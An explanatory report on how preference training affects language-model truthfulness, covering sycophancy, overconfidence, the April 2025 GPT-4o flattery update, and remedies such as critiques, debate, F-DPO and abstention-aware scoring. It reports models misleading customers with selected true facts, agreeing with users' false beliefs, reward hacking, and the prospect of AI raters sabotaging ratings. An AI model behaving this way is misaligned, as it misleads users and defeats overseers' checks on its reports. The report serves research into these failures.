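The index measures indifference to the truth. It is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model had mostly kept its information about the products and stopped using it to decide what to say.

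Training made customers happier, at least at the time, and the share of answers that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%. But it also made the chatbot mislead customers more often with selected true facts, and those answers harmed customers' purchases nearly twice as much as before.

This setup is close to the worst case for preference training. The models were small, the reward was based on the customer's satisfaction before using the product, and "yes" was nearly always the most pleasing answer. On two other sets of questions, about advice and politics, misleading language rose by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. Four of the eight increases were for empty or vague wording, which is not the same as a false claim.

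### What happens to expressions of doubt

An honest model sometimes has to say that it isn't sure, but preference training tends to discourage this. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined datasets that developers use for preference training and found that annotators were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. This fits Hosking and colleagues' experiment, in which people gave hesitant answers the worst ratings.

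Reward models pick up the same bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. A model trained with those scores can get a higher score by saying it is 95% sure rather than 60% sure, with no extra penalty if it is wrong.

OpenAI reported a related effect in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before the final stages of training, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to answers on a multiple-choice exam differed from how often it was right by about 1 percentage point on average. Afterwards they differed by about 7 points. Those stages included RLHF and other training. The model's internal probabilities had become a worse guide to its accuracy, so the damage went beyond the confident tone of its answers.

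### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

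OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A later account, on 2 May, gave more detail about the training.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several rewards, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The update added another reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

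OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the release, and most of them looked good:

- Its standard test questions, including those about behaviour, showed no general problem. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

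OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please users too much, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers that people liked.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and planned to let some volunteers try models early.

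OpenAI never published an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell how much of the change that reward caused. The episode does show that feedback from real users can push a model towards flattery without the developer noticing. OpenAI's accounts contain no figures on factual accuracy, so we also can't tell how many more false claims the model made after the update.

### Does a warmer manner cost accuracy?

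Preference training may also reduce accuracy indirectly, by rewarding a pleasant manner that comes with more errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested part of this idea in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to imitate chatbot replies from real conversations, which had been rewritten in a warmer style with the instruction to keep the content the same. They did not use preference training.

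The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for the model and the test, was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief.

Press reports gave larger numbers. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract mentions increases in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. Those figures must come from particular models and conditions, because the average increase on each of the four tests was below 10 points. The announcement's other headline figure, that warm models were 40% more likely to support false beliefs, is a relative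 increase.

Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, concise replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the warm models' extra errors probably came from the warm style and not from retraining in general. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

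Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to real preference training, although software rather than people gave the rewards. They had a language model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some schemes equated the value with agreeing with the user. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

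They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with each scheme, and another copy with a scheme that rewarded the opposite. The models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. The gap grew with training, as the formula predicts. It was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500.

A gap of 3 points is small, particularly since the researchers had searched for 20 values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Rewarding a model for kindness doesn't have to make it less truthful, but it can if kindness is defined carelessly.

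### Models in use in 2026

Current models vary widely in how often they agree with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from Meta and four other companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

Adding a short profile of the user just before the question increased the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message.

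An, Song and colleagues (2026) pressured models more crudely in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, with insults, demands for obedience and threats to withdraw approval. This made models less accurate on exam questions, and some of the more advanced models were more susceptible than weaker ones.

Neither study compared a model before and after preference training, so neither shows what that training did to these models. But preference training evidently doesn't always make a model sycophantic, since companies that use human preferences somewhere in training have produced some models that almost never give in to a mistaken user and others that do so nearly half the time.

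### When truthfulness improves

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the best-known example of models becoming more truthful after training on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only text the user supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

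Preference training can't be credited with all of InstructGPT's improvement, because the model had first learned to imitate good answers that people had written. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, gives separate figures for the two stages. These figures differ slightly from those in the paper.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitating written answers | After preference training as well |
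|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Answers with made-up information | 41% | 8% | 17% |

Preference training accounts for the whole gain on TruthfulQA, but it also doubled the rate of made-up information, reversing part of the reduction from imitation training. Comparing the final model only with GPT-3 would hide this increase, because the final model still makes up less information than GPT-3.

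Later models have become more accurate too. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that, with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Arena's fact-checks also showed that OpenAI's models became steadily more accurate while growing more popular with voters. A company can therefore keep training on what users like and still improve accuracy, though preference training may not have contributed to these gains. The models also differ from their predecessors in size, data, reasoning and access to search.

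### What separates the good cases from the bad ones

The rater's access to the facts seems to matter most. In the disputed experiment, the reading model learned nothing useful when the reward model wasn't given the story, and gained 23 points when the reward model had it. The shopping assistant's customers couldn't check its claims, so they gave good ratings to false ones.

Preference training can make a model less truthful even on tasks where people can check the answers. InstructGPT's annotators had the source text when they judged summaries, but preference training still increased the amount of made-up information. They may not have compared every sentence with the source, and OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data.

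Instructions probably also explain part of the difference between datasets. Arena voters choose whichever answer they prefer, and they strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. The annotators, questions and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Better evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose reward model chose more truthful answers when they changed only the request placed before the conversation.

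Developers can also add a reward or penalty that depends directly on whether an answer is true. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreeing with false claims that would stop training from making such agreement more common. In the simplest case, it equals the extra reward that agreement gets. They didn't test the penalty, which would require software that can reliably detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the false claim. This is hard when the agreement is only implied.

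Tasks with known answers don't require such software. In one version of their experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers. The models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled the evaluators far less often.

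## How can feedback be collected so that accuracy counts?

Accuracy counts for more when raters can find errors, so the most useful changes give raters evidence to check or add fact-checks to their votes afterwards. In one large experiment, raters who saw search results and quotations helped raise an AI fact-checker's accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. But fact-checking software makes mistakes too, and different models often make the same ones. Scores that count only right answers also encourage guessing.

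In the earlier invented example, a polished wrong answer beats a plain right one, partly because only 20% of readers notice the error. A remedy can help more readers notice the error, get people to give more weight to the errors they notice, or reduce the difference in style. The table shows the effect of each change on its own.

| Change to the example | Share who choose the right answer |
|---|---|
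| None | 47% |
| Readers who notice the error give accuracy twice the weight | 50% |
| Both answers are equally polished | 58% |
| 60% of readers notice the error | 64% |

Doubling the weight on accuracy barely helps here, because 80% of readers don't know there is an error. It would help much more if most readers saw the error but hardly cared about it.

### Asking about accuracy separately

The easiest remedy is to ask people which answer is more accurate and, separately, which one they like more. This should give accuracy more weight and keep style out of the judgment, but it doesn't show where the errors are.

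Suppose the question works perfectly in the example, so the 20% who notice the error all choose the right answer, and everyone else ignores the polish and guesses. The right answer then gets 60% of the votes. If the people who missed the error instead treat polish as a sign of accuracy, they split as they did before, and the right answer gets only 50%.

People seem to be closer to the 50% case. In Wu and Aji's experiment, a separate question about accuracy helped GPT-4 but not the crowdworkers, so it may work for judges who can already recognise the errors. Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests that asking raters to look for errors first may also help.

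Separate scores also let the developer decide how much accuracy should count, whereas a single vote leaves that to each rater. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a training reward with one term for truth and another for the user's preferences, and the developer sets the weight between them. It also penalises a model if its accuracy varies with the user's social group. The method works only for questions whose correct answers are already known, because the truth term requires them.

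### Experts, sources and time

Experts and careful annotators notice more errors, but they still miss many. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers and tried to keep the style unchanged. Excluding ties, three annotators preferred the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time. If they always chose correctly when they noticed the errors and guessed when they didn't, they noticed them only about 54% of the time.

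Giving raters the sources makes checking quicker. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3, searched the web and collected quotations, so raters could check its claims against them instead of researching each question themselves. In 56% of comparisons, the raters preferred its answers to ones written by people using the same browsing tool.

DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. On one set of factual questions, raters judged 80% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. That share rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

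Both systems chose the evidence that raters saw, so raters couldn't tell what had been left out. WebGPT's developers warned that a more capable model might pick sources that people find convincing, rather than ones that give a fair picture. A real quotation can also support a false claim. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

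*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a more recent project that collects preference data for reward models, lets annotators check answers with search engines and leading language models, which the organisers of *HelpSteer3-Preference* had barred. Annotators start with pairs that have an objective answer and are unlikely to be controversial. Language models check the objective pairs in advance to save the annotators time. Annotators discard a pair if they can't tell which answer is better.

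These rules should help annotators catch a larger share of the errors in the pairs that are kept. But discarding pairs that annotators can't decide between also removes some of the errors that are hardest to find, so a reward model is trained on fewer of them. Annotators who rely on a language model to check answers may also repeat the model's mistakes.

### Help from an AI fact-checker

How much AI help improves people's fact-checking depends on what they see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Better-qualified raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed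 on the verdict.

For the 280 sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority verdict of human raters. They kept the AI's verdict for the rest.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Single human raters, on average | 75.1% |
| The majority of several human raters | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The AI, with human raters for its 280 least certain verdicts | 89.3% |
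| The same, with human raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of help on these sentences. Search results with quotations worked best. They raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and made no reliable difference where it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they relied on the verdict too much. Their accuracy rose to about 86% on the sentences the AI got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the ones it got wrong.

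How much people rely on AI also depends on their attitude to it. In a labelling task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected than those with a negative view. Bonuses for the most accurate annotators made no meaningful difference.

The quotations no longer helped in a later round, after raters had more practice. Unaided raters then got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1%. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

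Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters with quotations worked later than the unaided ones and some may have taken part before. In the final round, the AI with unaided human help reached 90.3%.

### Written critiques

A critique points out possible errors in an answer, so it can directly increase the share of errors that raters catch. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code for OpenAI's raters.

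Training a critic on votes would bring back the original problem, because raters might reward critiques that merely sound expert. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then rated critiques of that code. They knew where at least one bug was, so they could check whether a critique had found it.

Reviewers who wrote critiques without AI help caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. This was partly because some tasks required knowledge of particular code libraries.

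Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors. That figure also measures preference, so style may have affected it. The results for inserted bugs are stronger evidence, although inserted bugs differ from a model's natural mistakes.

The researchers also used the critic on training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a second rater. In 24% of these cases, the second rater found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

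CriticGPT also invented bugs, and longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. But their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the improved ratings, so they couldn't show that doing so would reduce its mistakes. They also point out that a critic can remove some human biases but add consistent biases of its own, which could make training worse.

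### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The format is meant to get each model to expose the other's errors, so that even judges who know less than the models detect more of them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the story, and software marked which of their quotations came from it. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions.

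| Method | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and possible answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because this helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But they became less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. Ordinary feedback on a single answer is closer to the setup with one consultant, since nobody argues the other side.

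These results depend on the verified quotations and on debaters having information that the judge lacks. Later experiments in which debaters had no such advantage have had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, showing raters two opposing fact-checks side by side didn't make them more accurate.

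Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life". They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left people wrong about four times in ten. A consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The percentages suggest that only about 90 people were in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

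A confidence-weighted vote among several people who had read the debate raised accuracy further, to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other gave no improvement over reading it alone.

Debate helped model judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people and ordinary model judges were both roughly 70% accurate after a debate.

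Some researchers now also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues report that this led to less reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task well) than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

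### Correcting votes before training

Developers can also leave the voting as it is and correct the data afterwards. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called F-DPO.

It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO compares how much more likely the model has become to give the winning answer, relative to the losing one, since training began:

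m = log(π(winner) / π(loser)) − log(π₀(winner) / π₀(loser))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The training penalty, or loss, is:

loss = −log σ(k × m)

As before, σ turns a gap into a probability. The number k (β in the paper) controls how close the model stays to its original version. At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Making the winner more likely relative to the loser raises m and lowers the loss. The formula does not depend on whether the winning answer is true.

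F-DPO adds facts in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini labels each answer. The label h is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it isn't.
2. If a false answer beat a factual one, the software swaps them, so the factual answer becomes the winner.
3. The software calculates Δh = h(loser) − h(winner). After the swap, this is 1 if only the losing answer is false, and 0 if both answers have the same label.
4. Training uses a new loss with an added margin, λ:

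loss = −log σ(k × (m − λ × Δh))

Suppose the two-r's answer beat "Three." in a vote. DPO would train the model to miscount. F-DPO would swap the preferred and rejected answers, training the model to say "Three." If both answers are true or both are false, F-DPO keeps the original preference, which can still depend on style.

The margin affects how hard training pushes the model on each pair. The push is proportional to 1 − σ(k × (m − λ × Δh)). The researchers set λ to 100. If k is 0.1, the push in ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.05 by the time m reaches 30. With the margin, the push towards the factual answer starts about twice as strong, at nearly 1, and is still nearly 1 when m reaches 30.

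The researchers trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, including some with errors deliberately inserted using a language model. The table shows the share of each model's answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
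| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual by this measure. F-DPO did better than DPO for every model, but it still left Gemma 2 2B less factual than before training.

Swapping and the margin each helped. For Qwen2.5 14B, swapping alone reduced the rate from DPO's 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%. For Gemma 2 9B, swapping alone worked slightly better than using both. Judging from the formula, the margin probably works without swapping because it almost eliminates the effect on training of pairs in which a false answer beat a factual one (Δh = −1).

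These figures probably overstate the gain in accuracy. GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could improve its score by learning what GPT-4o mini rates highly. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human judgments on a sample, but it also gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied with a request to help break encryption, and 9 to one that refused. Part of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests more often.

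The labelling instructions were also very strict. GPT-4o mini had to label any vague, incomplete or unverifiable answer as false, so an honest "I'm not sure" could easily be labelled false.

The effects were smaller on other questions. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, most models already made few errors and changed little. Qwen3 8B's error rate there rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, even though it had improved the most on the researchers' own test.

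F-DPO in effect gives accuracy absolute priority over style whenever the labels differ, so a wrong label can overturn a correct vote and make training push harder in the wrong direction.

### Why counting right answers isn't enough

Votes may be a poor measure of accuracy, but rewarding a model for each correct answer instead would encourage it to guess, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so a model gets the highest expected score by never admitting ignorance.

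Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets six right. If only correct answers earn points, the second model scores 76 and the first 70, even though the second made 24 false claims and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with made-up details. People's votes have the same fault, since voters usually prefer another answer to an admission of ignorance.

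Their solution is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. The scores are then:

- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer

If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 80% sure scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer. At 70%, its average is −0.2, so it should say it doesn't know.

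| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 40% confidence | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

At t = 0.75, the guesser in the example would score 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the honest model would still score 70.

The same rule could apply to raters. Jain and colleagues let people choose "Can't confidently assess" but counted that response as wrong, so a rater who didn't know the answer would score better by guessing.

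The rule rewards honesty as well as accuracy, because the best policy is to answer only when the model's own information supports the answer strongly enough. But the model has to estimate well how likely it is to be right, and the later stages of GPT-4's training made it worse at this. The right confidence threshold for answering also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, so a date off by a day counts against the model as much as one off by a century.

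Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule without testing it in training. Applying it also requires knowing which answers are right, which is easy for a test with an answer key but hard for everyday questions.

### Fact-checkers that make the same mistakes

Automated fact-checkers can supply those verdicts cheaply, and Arena's combined ranking already depends on them. One way to guard against their mistakes is to take the majority verdict of several models. This works well only if the models make different mistakes, and two studies from 2026 show that they often make the same ones.

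In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations fits a story. For each item, the answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best single model beat the majority vote.

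All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

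Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 between judges, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

These items measured agreement with human opinion about language, not with facts about the world. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem with newer models on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, so together they gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten votes from weaker open models gave about as much as 3.5 independent judges.

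On RewardBench, leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as Google's models did with each other. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough. Mixing six leading models with five weaker ones made the panel more independent, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety comparisons, however, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

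Shared errors are especially harmful in training. If the model in training and all of its fact-checkers treat the same false claim as true, every check will reward it, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. Sending only uncertain cases to people, as Jain and colleagues did, wouldn't catch the error either.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. People could add to that set by checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts. At the error rate Kohli found, about nine of every 100 verdicts checked would be wrong.

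### Questions with no answer to check

Many questions, including most in the PRISM conversations, have no correct answer for a fact-checker to find. For these, developers still need to know what people prefer.

Jain and colleagues expect that people will still need to be involved in rating answers even if AI becomes better at it. People are by definition the authority on their own preferences, and those preferences change, so a model that predicts them well today could be wrong about a new situation. They also warn that more capable AI raters might deliberately sabotage the ratings.

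A single answer often mixes facts with matters of judgment. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. A fact-checker or an expert can look up the fees and the rules for public funding. The family should decide how to weigh the parent's independence against their safety, and whether a blunt or a gentle answer is more useful to them.

A developer could have the facts checked first, correct or remove answers with serious errors, and then ask people to choose among the answers that remain. People might still pick the longer or more flattering answer, but they would no longer pick one that gives the wrong fee because it has a neat table.
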